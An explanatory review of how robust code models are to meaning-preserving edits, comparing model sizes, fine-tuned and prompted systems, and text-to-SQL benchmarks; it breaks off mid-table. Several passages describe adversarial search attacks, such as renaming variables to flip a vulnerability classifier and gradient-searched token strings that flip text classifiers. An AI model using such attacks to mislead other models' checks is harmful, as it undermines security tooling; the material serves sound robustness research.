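# Robustness of large pre-trained and small fine-tuned code models, and the effect of fine-tuning data size

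## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

A code model is a neural network trained to read or write program code. Code models complete half-written functions, translate programs between languages, search code collections and flag functions that may contain a security flaw. Many are brittle, which means that a model that answered correctly may give a wrong answer after a variable is renamed or a request is reworded, even though the meaning is the same. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct under such changes. Engineers who need a code model can train a small one further on their single task, or they can write instructions for a very large general model. Whether the large model is also more robust depends a good deal on what one measures and on what else differs between the two.

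### Two kinds of system

Nearly all code models begin with pre-training, a broad stage of training on large collections of unlabeled code and text. Researchers hide or alter parts of the data and adjust the network's parameters, or internal weights, so that it gets better at recovering the original. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) pre-trained a network of 125 million parameters on 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages. CodeBERT is an encoder, which means it turns its input into numbers that represent it. To get a classification, an engineer has to add an output layer and train it.

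Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples from one task or domain. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT on 21,854 C functions, each labeled as vulnerable or not. C is not among CodeBERT's six pre-training languages. The resulting model only classifies functions as vulnerable or not, and it was right on 63.76% of its test functions.

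At the other end of the scale, DeepSeek (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The company pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To have the model check a C function, a user pastes the function beneath an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples. This is called prompting, and it does not change the model's weights.

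Unlike prompted models, fine-tuned models have been trained further on labelled examples of the particular task. The usual label for this contrast, "pre-trained against fine-tuned", is a bit loose because DeepSeek also trained its model after pre-training. It first produced separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, then merged their skills into one network.

### Changing the input without changing the meaning

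A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to a model's input to see whether the output stays correct. Take this short Python function:

```python
def count_long(words, n):
    """Count the words that have more than n letters."""
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > n:
            total += 1
    return total
```

In some tests the model sees the whole function and has to classify it. In others it sees only the first line and the docstring (the description in triple quotes), sometimes with half of the body, and has to write the rest. The common perturbations look like this:

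| Perturbation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Typo in the docstring | "Cuont the words that have more than n letters." |
| Paraphrase of the docstring | "Return how many words are longer than n letters." |
| Renamed function | `count_long` becomes `countLong` |
| Renamed variable | `total` becomes `VAR_0` everywhere |
| For-loop to while-loop | `i = 0` and `while i < len(words):`, with `words[i]` for `w` and `i += 1` at the end of each pass |
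| Dead code | `if False: total = 0` appears before the loop and never runs |
| Formatting | a blank line after the docstring, or tabs for spaces |

A meaning-preserving transformation is a rewrite of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Rewrites described this way need checking. The while-loop above behaves like the original if `words` is a list, but it crashes if `words` is a set, because Python cannot look up the items of a set by number. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check in which 23 of 39 published transformations for C and C++ code changed what the code did. If a model changes its answer after an edit that changes the code's behaviour, the new answer may well be right, but the test will mark it wrong.

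Rewording carries the same risk to a lesser degree. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed five programmers pairs of original and perturbed prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. For the other 10%, a failure may be due partly to the test rather than the model.

A model's measured robustness depends on which valid perturbations are used to test it. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) tested CodeGen-2B-mono, a code generator with two billion parameters, by changing the task description. The model's score fell by 4.88% of its original value under sentence-level changes, 12.20% under character-level changes and 24.08% under word-level changes. The way testers construct a rewrite also matters. In clone detection, where a model judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing,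 *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) found that different constructions within one family of rewrites could expose different errors, even when the locations and number of edits were the same.

A bad model can also look robust. For example, a classifier that answers "safe" for every input will never change its answer under perturbation. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) found a similar insensitivity to input in six leading models of the time. When 90% of a programming prompt was deleted, the models still produced code that passed the original tests in 85% of cases, which suggests that they recognised the problem and reused a stock solution. A good model keeps its answer when only the wording changes and gives a different one when the meaning changes, but most robustness tests for code check only whether the answer stays the same.

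### Random changes, searched-for changes and shifted data

A tester can pick the typo or the new variable name at random, without using the model's output. The tester can also search for an edit by querying the model repeatedly and keeping the edits that lower its confidence in the right answer, until the answer changes. Yang and colleagues search over variable names in this way, and in one very short C function, renaming `buffer` to `queue` was enough to change the model's answer.

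Testing a model on random changes to its input estimates how often ordinary variation causes errors. A search looks for any variation that causes an error, so it nearly always gives worse figures, and they worsen as the tester makes more queries. If one model loses a tenth of its correct answers to random renaming and another loses half to a search, those figures don't show which model is more robust.

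Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It can arise without anyone editing the code, when new code comes from other programmers, a later year or another language. *CodeS* (2022) is a benchmark for such shifts in Java and Python. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers five types of shift: token, syntax, author, time and programming language.

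Some tests of distribution shift are in effect perturbation tests. For several tasks, including defect detection and code search, Shi and colleagues produced the token and syntax shifts by rewriting every test program, so each shifted program can be compared with its original. Tests of a shift in author or period instead compare two different sets of programs, one of which may be easier. In one Python classification task, all five of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored between 1.08 and 1.59 percentage points higher on programs from the other time period, a gain that is hard to attribute to robustness.

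### The metrics, and how they disagree

Three quantities cover most of the literature. For a test of N problems:

clean accuracy = problems solved in their original form / N

perturbed accuracy = problems solved in their perturbed form / N

relative drop = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

A code model solves a problem if the program it writes passes the problem's tests. Papers on code generation often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

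Suppose a small model solves 20 of 100 problems and still solves 14 of them under perturbation, while a large model solves 60 and still solves 36. The large model has higher perturbed accuracy, 36% against 14%. But it also has a larger relative drop, since it loses 24 of its 60 solutions (40%) and the small model loses only 6 of its 20 (30%). Someone choosing a tool today should probably care more about perturbed accuracy, though the 40% drop might worry someone who wants to know whether large models understand code less superficially.

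But the relative drop can mislead here too, because each model's drop is measured on a different set of problems. The 20 problems that the small model solves are probably the easy ones. Suppose the large model also solves those 20 and keeps 18 of them, along with 18 of the 40 harder problems that only it can solve. Its total is still 36, but its drop on the shared problems is 10%, compared with 30% for the small model. The order therefore reverses again, and few papers report the results on shared problems that would show this.

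Robustness estimates are noisy when a model solves few problems. If the small model keeps 14 of its 20 correct answers (70%), the usual 95% interval for its true rate is about 48% to 85%. For 36 of 60 (60%), the interval is about 47% to 71%. A ten-point difference means little with so few problems. HumanEval, a standard Python benchmark, has only 164 problems, so a weak model's relative drop may be calculated from about 20 solved problems.

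Worst-case robustness is a stricter measure, and ReCode made it common for code generation:

worst-case robustness = problems solved under every one of s perturbations / N

Wang and colleagues use five random versions of each type of change, and they count a problem as solved only if the model solves all five. They also extend the measure to repeated attempts. If the model makes n attempts at each version of a problem, and r of those attempts succeed on all s versions, the problem's score is 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one that succeeded on every version. With a single attempt, the measure reduces to the simple share above.

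Worst-case figures from tests with different numbers of perturbed versions are not comparable, because a model is less likely to pass every version when there are more of them. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any one version and its failures were independent, it would pass all of five versions 59% of the time and all of fifty about 0.5% of the time. Real failures cluster on the same problems, so the actual drop is smaller.

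For searches, the standard figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = inputs for which the search changes the answer / inputs the model first got right

The denominator of the attack success rate includes only the inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, so initial errors don't count against a classifier, whether it is right 64% or 97% of the time. This makes the measure similar to the relative drop. If a search had caused the losses in the invented example, the attack success rates would be 30% and 40%.

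A model's accuracy can stay the same under perturbation even when individual results change. If a model tested on a hundred problems loses six correct answers under perturbation and gains six others by luck, its relative drop is zero, although twelve results have changed. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of problems whose result changes in either direction.

The last metric comes from image recognition. Better models tend to do better on shifted data too, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) first fits a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on shifted data from ordinary accuracy, using models that have had no special treatment for robustness. Then:

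effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

If the curve predicted 16% shifted accuracy for models that solve 20% of the problems and 30% for models that solve 60%, the small model in the invented case would score two points below its prediction and the large one six points above. This measure accounts for the unequal starting points, but drawing the curve requires results from many other models. The same paper also measures how much a treatment changes shifted accuracy, since a model can be above the curve even if the treatment did not improve its shifted accuracy.

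### Four differences in one comparison

Comparing a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one on the same test, using an agreed metric, does not show why one did better, because the models differ in size, breadth of pre-training, method of adaptation, and how closely their training data matches the test.

Isolating the effect of size requires models from one family that share the same training data and adaptation method. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that most earlier comparisons used a prompted model of 175 billion parameters and a fine-tuned one of 350 million, then attributed the smaller model's weaker performance on unfamiliar data to fine-tuning. They ran both methods on the same seven models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with 16 examples each, and found that the two methods generalised about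 equally well. In one task, a fine-tuned model of 6.7 billion parameters did about as well on unfamiliar data as a prompted one of 30 billion. The study used English sentence tasks and tiny training sets, so its results cannot be applied directly to code models fine-tuned on thousands of functions, but it does show that a difference in model size can be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

Mosbach and colleagues also isolate the method of adaptation by giving the same model, at each size, the same number of examples, once in the prompt and once as training data. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, instead test each base model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary examples, and after perturbation-aware fine-tuning, which uses perturbed examples. Including the version trained on ordinary examples lets them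 separate the benefit of perturbed examples from the benefit of extra training.

The effect of pre-training breadth is harder to isolate. The ideal comparison would vary only the pre-training data and hold model size and fine-tuning fixed. Comparing CodeBERT with the base version of RoBERTa comes close, because the two share an architecture but RoBERTa was pre-trained on ordinary text. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned both in the same way. When program syntax shifted in a Java classification task, RoBERTa lost 12.27 points of accuracy and CodeBERT lost 12.07. When tokens shifted in Java code search, RoBERTa lost 19.55 points and CodeBERT lost 14.44 on a measure of how high the right result ranks. Pre-training on code seems to have helped in the search task and hardly at all in the classification task, though a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect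 of the amount.

The comparison also depends on how closely the training data match the test data. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compares UniXcoder, a pre-trained code model fine-tuned on a collection of vulnerable functions called BigVul, with six large general models that were prompted without fine-tuning. All were tested on functions from BigVul. On unperturbed functions, UniXcoder reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.85, while the large models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. UniXcoder's lead may come partly from skill at finding flaws and partly from familiarity with BigVul's projects and labelling habits. To separate these effects, one would test every model on functions from another source or fine-tune a large model on the same training set. Large models can also have an advantage if their pre-training data included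 a public benchmark.

A mismatch of this kind can distort the robustness figures as well as the clean ones. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined image models that had seemed unusually robust when prompted without task-specific training. Earlier evaluations had measured every model's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset many of the rival models had trained on. The apparent advantage shrank once the evaluation accounted for the different training data. Similarly, a small code model tested on the benchmark it was fine-tuned on gets a higher clean score partly because the code is familiar. It loses that advantage on unfamiliar code, and the drop looks like a lack of robustness.

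## Are larger code models more robust than smaller ones of the same kind?

In most tests, a larger code model solves more perturbed problems than a smaller model from the same family, mainly because it solves more problems overall. It is much less clear that the larger model loses a smaller share of its correct answers when problems are perturbed. The results differ by task, model family and type of perturbation, and the published conclusions are sometimes stronger than the numbers support.

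### Writing Python

In ReCode, the early reference point, Wang and colleagues applied over 30 transformations to two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and the larger MBPP (974 short tasks). The transformations fall into four categories: docstrings, function names, syntax (dead code, renamed variables, rewritten loops) and format. They tested CodeGen at 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters, InCoder at 1 and 6 billion, and GPT-J at 6 billion. CodeGen comes in a "multi" version, trained on several programming languages, and a "mono" version, given extra training on Python.

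The worst-case scoring is especially severe here because it covers all the transformations in a category at once, which for docstrings means 38 prompts per problem.

By this measure the average worst-case robustness of CodeGen-mono rose from 0.174 at 2 billion parameters to 0.217 at 16 billion. The share of problems whose result changed in either direction rose too, from 27.90% to 35.91%, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models "may risk overfitting". (Their tables give slightly different averages. The worst-case entries average 0.170 for the 2B model and 0.174 for the 6B one, so nearly all the gain comes between 6B and 16B.)

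The second figure is a share of all problems, so the overfitting interpretation doesn't follow from it. Larger models solve more problems to begin with, so they have more correct answers to lose. Averaged over the four categories and both benchmarks, the 2B model solved 35% of the problems in their original form and the 16B model solved 46%. Perturbation lowered these shares by 18 and 24 percentage points respectively, a drop of a little over half for each model.

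The relative drop corrects for this. Here it compares clean accuracy with the worst-case score:

| CodeGen-mono | HumanEval 2B | 6B | 16B | MBPP 2B | 6B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 47% | 60% | 58% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
| Function names | 39% | 44% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Syntax | 73% | 71% | 71% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Format | 33% | 47% | 36% | 26% | 46% | 29% |

On HumanEval, the 16B model had a larger relative drop than the 2B model under docstring changes but a smaller one under function-name changes, and both differences are based on few problems. Under docstring changes, the 2B model lost 18 of the 38 problems it had solved (47%) and the 16B model lost 29 of 50 (58%). If the 16B model had lost three fewer, its drop would have been 52%. Under function-name changes, both models lost 15 problems, a drop of 39% for the 2B model and 30% for the 16B model. On MBPP,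 which has about six times as many problems, the drops at 2B and 16B are within about three percentage points of each other in every category. Size therefore seems to have no effect on the relative drop.

An unchanged drop may still undersell the larger model, since ReCode's tables don't give separate results for the problems that both models solved.

Comparing only two model sizes can mislead. Format changes made the 6B model lose almost half its correct answers on both benchmarks, far more than the 2B or 16B model lost. Testing only the 2B and 6B models would therefore suggest that larger models are less robust, while testing only the 6B and 16B models would suggest the opposite.

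Each category also combines changes with different effects. In HumanEval's syntax category, dead code alone lowers the 16B model's score to 0.159, the same score as for all the syntax changes together, so that row of the table mostly measures the effect of dead code. Renaming variables, by contrast, led to a larger drop for the 16B model than for the 2B model under all three renaming schemes, although the counts are small. When `VAR_0` replaced the most-used variable, the 2B model lost one of the 66 problems it had solved, and the 16B model lost nine of its 90.

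InCoder is better evidence that larger models are more robust. The 6B version had a smaller relative drop than the 1B version in seven of the eight comparisons. On MBPP, for example, function-name changes caused a 56% drop for the 6B model and a 63% drop for the 1B model. However, the 1B model was very weak and solved only 17 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

### Same size, different training

ReCode also compares CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J at the same size, 6B. CodeGen had the highest worst-case robustness in every category on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that its more diverse pre-training data may explain this.

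This comparison can't isolate the effect of data breadth, because the three models also differ in the amount of code in their training data and in how they were trained. InCoder, for example, was also trained to fill gaps in the middle of a file. The models differ somewhat in architecture too, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. The CodeGen results are evidence against a benefit from breadth, since at 6B the Python-focused mono version beat the multi version in all eight comparisons. Training on Python seems a simpler explanation than breadth, because every test was in Python.

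Wang and colleagues add that CodeGen does worse on the relative measures, and they suspect that it relies on spurious features of its training data. Their HumanEval results are mixed on whether CodeGen does worse, but on MBPP, both versions of CodeGen-6B had smaller relative drops than InCoder-6B and GPT-J in all four categories.

### Other programming languages

These models handle Python best, so a gain or loss in robustness with size might not carry over to other languages. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, adapted ReCode's perturbations to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also raised the average number of tests per problem from about seven to more than 700, so fewer wrong programs pass by accident.

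Rabbi and colleagues tested two model families, InCoder (1B and 6B) and CodeGen-multi (2B and 6B), in two sizes each. With four categories and three languages, each family gives twelve comparisons of the worst-case relative drop. The larger InCoder had the smaller drop in eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. The larger CodeGen-multi did better in five and worse in seven. These results support their conclusion that size does not reliably predict robustness.

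The most striking reversal is for renamed functions in Java, where CodeGen's drop grew from 40% at 2B to 64% at 6B. This is less alarming given how few problems are involved. After the renaming, the 2B model still solved roughly 14 of the 23 problems it had solved before, and the 6B model roughly 9 of 25.

Models of about the same size differed at least as much as models of different sizes. In that same test, InCoder-6B and CodeGen-6B each lost 64% of their answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a later model from Alibaba, lost 45%, and Magicoder-6.7B, which had extra training on instructions built from open-source code, lost 19%. Magicoder had a smaller drop than Qwen2.5-Coder in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Because these models have nearly the same number of parameters, the 45-point gap between the highest and lowest losses is most likely due to differences in training.

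### Fine-tuned models that repair bugs

Most of the models above were not fine-tuned for the task. Fewer studies compare sizes of small fine-tuned models. One compares T5 models that write database queries. Another, *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026), covers program repair, in which a model receives a faulty function and has to return a correct one. Rabbi and Yang tested three sizes of CodeT5 (about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters) and two of PLBART, all of which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on bug fixes. They rewrote faulty Java functions in eight ways and gave each model ten attempts per bug.

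The large version of CodeT5 had a smaller relative drop in score than the small version under all seven transformations compared here, which exclude one that applied to only seven bugs. Swapping a for-loop and a while-loop lowered the small model's score by 17% and the large model's by 5%. Inserting a try-catch block, which intercepts errors, lowered them by 43% and 31%, respectively. Rabbi and Yang report that robustness does not correlate with size and that larger models often degrade more, which is too strong for CodeT5.

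The claim fits the other comparisons better. CodeT5-large beat CodeT5-base under only four of the seven transformations, and PLBART-large also beat PLBART-base under four. Many of these gaps are only two or three bugs. Every version of CodeT5 lost at least half its score when a local variable was renamed, and using a model more than ten times the size reduced that loss only from 57% to 51%.

### Reading code

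The clearest gains from size appear on a different task, predicting what a short Python program returns, which requires following code but not writing it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 of these questions. The models included four sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Llama 3.1.

They combined three structural changes into one: generic names such as `Var_1`, needlessly complicated conditions, and code that has no effect. They also tried false comments, false print statements, and plausible but wrong hints about the answer. None of these alters what the program returns. The structural changes and the misleading text each make up half of the overall score below.

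| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative drop, answering directly | Relative drop, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4% | 30.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.9% | 23.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.1% | 23.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.7% | 15.8% | 11.8% |

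When the models answered directly, the drop shrank with every increase in size, though only slightly from Qwen2.5 32B to 72B. This happened even though the larger models mostly had more correct answers to lose. The trend also largely held in the reverse task, where the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it. In that task, the structural changes made the four Qwen models lose 44%, 38%, 26% and 27% of their score, from smallest to largest, and the three Llama models 31%, 28% and 15%.

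There are exceptions. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B's score dropped more than the 7B model's. Wrong hints lowered the score by 14% for Qwen2.5-14B, 20% for the 32B model and 25% for the 72B model. Errors also grow with model size in some tests that swap identifiers. Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, whose sizes are not public, also did not fit the pattern.

Several differences between the studies could explain why size helps so much more visibly in CodeCrash than in ReCode. CodeCrash has nearly eight times as many questions as HumanEval, which makes a real trend easier to see. Its largest Llama model is about fifty times the size of its smallest, while the CodeGen models in ReCode span a factor of eight. CodeCrash also doesn't require a model to stay correct across dozens of versions of the same problem. Finally, size may affect reading a program, which CodeCrash tests, differently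 from writing one, which ReCode tests. Because the studies differ in all of these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Spaces and naming styles

*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changed only naming styles (`closestPair` to `closest_pair`) and optional spaces in code. A programmer would barely notice these changes, and even a small model should handle them easily, but an extra space can change how a model splits a name into tokens. The study tested Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder on fixing, summarising and translating code. Each came in three sizes, the smallest with between 1 and 3 billion parameters and the largest with over 30 billion.

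In Java, the broadest spacing rule puts a space after nearly every operator or bracket. It lowered Llama-3's accuracy by 6.1 points at 3B, 8.3 at 8B and only 0.4 at 70B. DeepSeek-Coder lost 4.5, 4.9 and 1.0 points at its three sizes, from smallest to largest. Qwen2.5-Coder never lost more than 1.3 points. So the largest models were mostly robust to this change, but in Llama-3 and DeepSeek-Coder the middle size was no more robust than the smallest. In Python, the losses were small and showed no clear pattern with size.

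Li and colleagues also counted how often an answer switched between right and wrong when a rule altered the input in ways that a compiler ignores. Even for a model as large as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate they tested, this happened on 6.09% of altered inputs on average, and on up to 60% under one rule.

### When a newer or different model confuses the comparison

When a larger model is also newer, its greater robustness may not come from its size. *TREAT* (2025) measured average relative drops under code perturbations of 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 30.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-32B, from the next generation, dropped only 4.0%, despite being smaller than the 72B model. The strongest reasoning models in that comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, had average drops within 3%.

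Comparing models of different kinds can also make the larger one look less robust. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), small changes to a prompt affected the security of code from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, more than they affected the security of code from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The two models come from different developers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. The paper also attributes the small model's apparent stability partly to its poorer baseline.

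### Smaller files with the same number of parameters

Quantization also makes a model smaller, without removing parameters. It stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models with their quantized versions. The models came from four families (Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGen and StarCoder2) and ranged from 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The perturbations were random capital letters, synonyms, and translation of the task description into German and back.

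The quantized model lost fewer points in 65 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with the rest tied. Fang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the conventional view that compression reduces quality. But a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and overlapping problems. A more cautious reading is that quantization did no visible harm to robustness.

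They also report that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters tend to gain from quantization, while those above 7 billion tend to do better without it. Llama's results on MBPP fit this pattern well, but the pattern is too inconsistent to rely on. DeepSeek-Coder gained most consistently at 6.7B, its middle size, and on HumanEval the original Llama models were usually more robust than the quantized ones at every size.

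### Fine-tuned text classifiers

None of the code studies varies only model size over a wide range. The closest experiment is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models to classify text rather than code. It used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Every model had the same 20,000 training examples for a given task, such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review was positive.

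This design avoids much of the problem of unequal starting accuracy. On the spam task, the smallest Pythia model was right 98% of the time and the largest 99%. But the perturbations were harsher than any in ReCode. The attacks appended a short string of tokens to the text. The strongest form used the model's gradients, which show how each token affects the error, to search for a string that would flip the answer.

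Size alone improved robustness in only some tasks. On film reviews, the median attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. In judging which of two words was longer, size gave no protection. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

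Howe and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a form of perturbation-aware fine-tuning that uses examples from attacks on the current model. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. A small model with this training could therefore be far more robust than a large one without it.

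Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more computation. After training on attack strings at the end of the text, large Pythia models also resisted most attacks that placed the string slightly earlier, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the very beginning.

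## Which is more robust at writing database queries, a small fine-tuned model or a large prompted one?

In an early direct test, the two were nearly equally robust overall. The large prompted model was more robust to changes in the database, while the small fine-tuned one was somewhat more robust to reworded questions. Small fine-tuned models have since overtaken the prompted models of 2023 and 2024 on reworded questions, but they can still fail badly when a database's layout changes in ways their training data didn't include.

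### The task and the test

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model sees the question and the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. Asked for the three youngest winners in a tennis database, it might write:

```sql
SELECT winner_name FROM matches ORDER BY winner_age LIMIT 3;
```

Models are usually scored on execution accuracy, the share of their queries that return the same results as a reference query. Spider, long the standard benchmark, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases and uses different databases for training and testing.

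*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turns Spider's 1,034 development questions into 17 test sets, with about 15,000 pairs of original and perturbed examples. Three sets change the database by replacing column names with synonyms, abbreviating them, or storing the same content differently, for example as a birth year instead of an age. Nine sets reword the question. The other five change what the question asks, and therefore the correct query, to test whether a model notices the change in meaning. For example, "3 youngest winners" might become "8 youngest winners".

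When Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to paraphrase 100 questions five times each, only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning. For the benchmark, they instead had a language model generate paraphrases of each type, and annotators who knew SQL picked out the valid ones.

### PICARD against Codex

PICARD is a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a general text model, fine-tuned on Spider's training questions. It also marks database values that match words in the question and blocks tokens that would make the query invalid. Codex, with about 175 billion parameters, is GPT-3 trained further on code from GitHub. It was not fine-tuned on Spider and was given only a prompt with the table definitions and a few sample rows.

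| Test | PICARD, before → after | Codex, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spider development set, unperturbed | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Column names replaced by synonyms | 73.0% → 56.5% | 68.9% → 62.0% |
| Column names abbreviated | 74.9% → 64.7% | 70.2% → 68.6% |
| Content stored differently | 88.7% → 43.7% | 78.8% → 51.6% |
| All database changes | 78.9% → 55.0% | 72.6% → 60.7% |
| All reworded questions | 76.0% → 65.0% | 75.3% → 60.8% |
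| All changed requests | 76.3% → 74.0% | 74.6% → 73.1% |
| All 17 sets | 76.6% → 65.9% | 74.6% → 64.4% |

(The "before" figures vary because each perturbation applies to only some of the questions.)

When the database changed, PICARD's score fell by a relative 30% and Codex's by 16%. When the questions were reworded, Codex's score fell more, by a relative 19% compared with 14% for PICARD. The two models tie overall partly because nine of the 17 test sets reword questions. If the three groups of tests counted equally, the overall drop would be 16% for PICARD and 13% for Codex.

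Codex had the most trouble when the phrasing only implied a column. For example, "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33?" doesn't mention names, though the reference query returns them. On such questions Codex fell from 80.8% to 51.1%, and PICARD from 86.9% to 64.9%. When questions used phrases like "worked the longest" in place of "the greatest number of years", Codex fell from 68.9% to 46.2% and PICARD lost only 2.5 points, though that set has just 119 questions. Codex did better than PICARD when the question named a database value differently, such as "US" for "USA". PICARD's value-matching aid helps on these questions, raising the underlying T5 model's score after rewording from 35.8% to 46.4%, but it compares strings, so it can miss a value written in another form.

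Chang and colleagues suggest that these differences come from Codex's training data. Code on GitHub contains many databases with abbreviated column names, which would explain why abbreviations lowered Codex's score by only 1.6 points. It contains much less conversational language, because programmers don't usually write docstrings the way people talk. They call their analysis "subjective" because OpenAI had not fully published the details of Codex. The comparison can't test their hypothesis, since the two systems also differ in size and fine-tuning, and PICARD has extra aids.

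### One model in three sizes

*Dr.Spider* also tests the effect of size more cleanly, by comparing T5-base, T5-large and T5-3B (about 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), all fine-tuned on the same Spider data. Of the questions they had answered correctly before perturbation, they still got 66.9%, 76.4% and 78.5% right afterwards. This measure is a little stricter than one minus the relative drop in accuracy, because it doesn't count questions that a model gets right only after perturbation.

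Larger models were therefore more robust here, even though they had more correct answers to lose. But most of the gain came from the first step up in size, and the second, roughly another fourfold increase, added only 2.1 points. Size helped most with database changes, where the three models kept 38.2%, 54.0% and 59.6% of their correct answers.

System design mattered at least as much as the second increase in model size. PICARD, which adds two aids to T5-3B, kept 83.0% of its correct answers, 4.5 points more than T5-3B alone. SmBoP uses a much smaller text encoder and builds a query up from smaller parts instead of writing it from left to right. It kept 65.1% of its correct answers under database changes, also more than T5-3B.

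### Small models catch up

PICARD and Codex are both old systems now. The 2024 paper *CodeS*, which is unrelated to the distribution-shift benchmark of the same name, describes a family of small models for text-to-SQL. The developers started with StarCoder, an open code model, continued pre-training it on 21.5 GB of SQL, other code and text, and then fine-tuned it on Spider. The paper compares the fine-tuned models on Dr.Spider with ZeroNL2SQL, which combines ChatGPT with a smaller language model.

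On reworded questions, the 7B and 15B versions of CodeS scored 74.3% and 75.2%, slightly above the ChatGPT-based system's 73.2%. On database changes, they scored 63.6% and 64.4%, below the ChatGPT-based system's 67.1%. As before, the fine-tuned models were ahead on wording and behind on databases. Over all 17 test sets, the three systems scored within 0.2 points of each other. These accuracies were all measured after perturbation, so they don't show which system lost the smallest share of its correct answers.

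Going from 1B to 3B to 7B raised the overall score from 66.3% to 72.8% to 75.0%, but the 15B model reached only 75.1%.

Results for CodeS fit the idea that pre-training on code helps explain Codex's strength with abbreviations. CodeS-3B is about the same size as PICARD and was also fine-tuned on Spider, but its base model was pre-trained on large amounts of code. With abbreviated column names, it scored 75.0%, against PICARD's 64.7%. However, CodeS also filters out irrelevant columns and adds explanatory comments to unclear names, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference. Handling abbreviations matters in practice because company databases often use them, while *SQLMorph* (2026) found that roughly 80% of the names in the development set of BIRD, a harder benchmark with larger databases, were natural.

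Small models are further ahead in more recent comparisons. In *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) took a 7B model already specialised in SQL, fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples with checked reasoning steps, and added a second model to correct its queries. They tested it on Spider-Syn, which replaces words in the questions with synonyms, and on Spider-DK, which requires some background knowledge. The comparison included OmniSQL, a 7B model fine-tuned on 2.5 million synthetic examples.

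| Model | Spider development set | Spider-Syn | Spider-DK | Relative drop on Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
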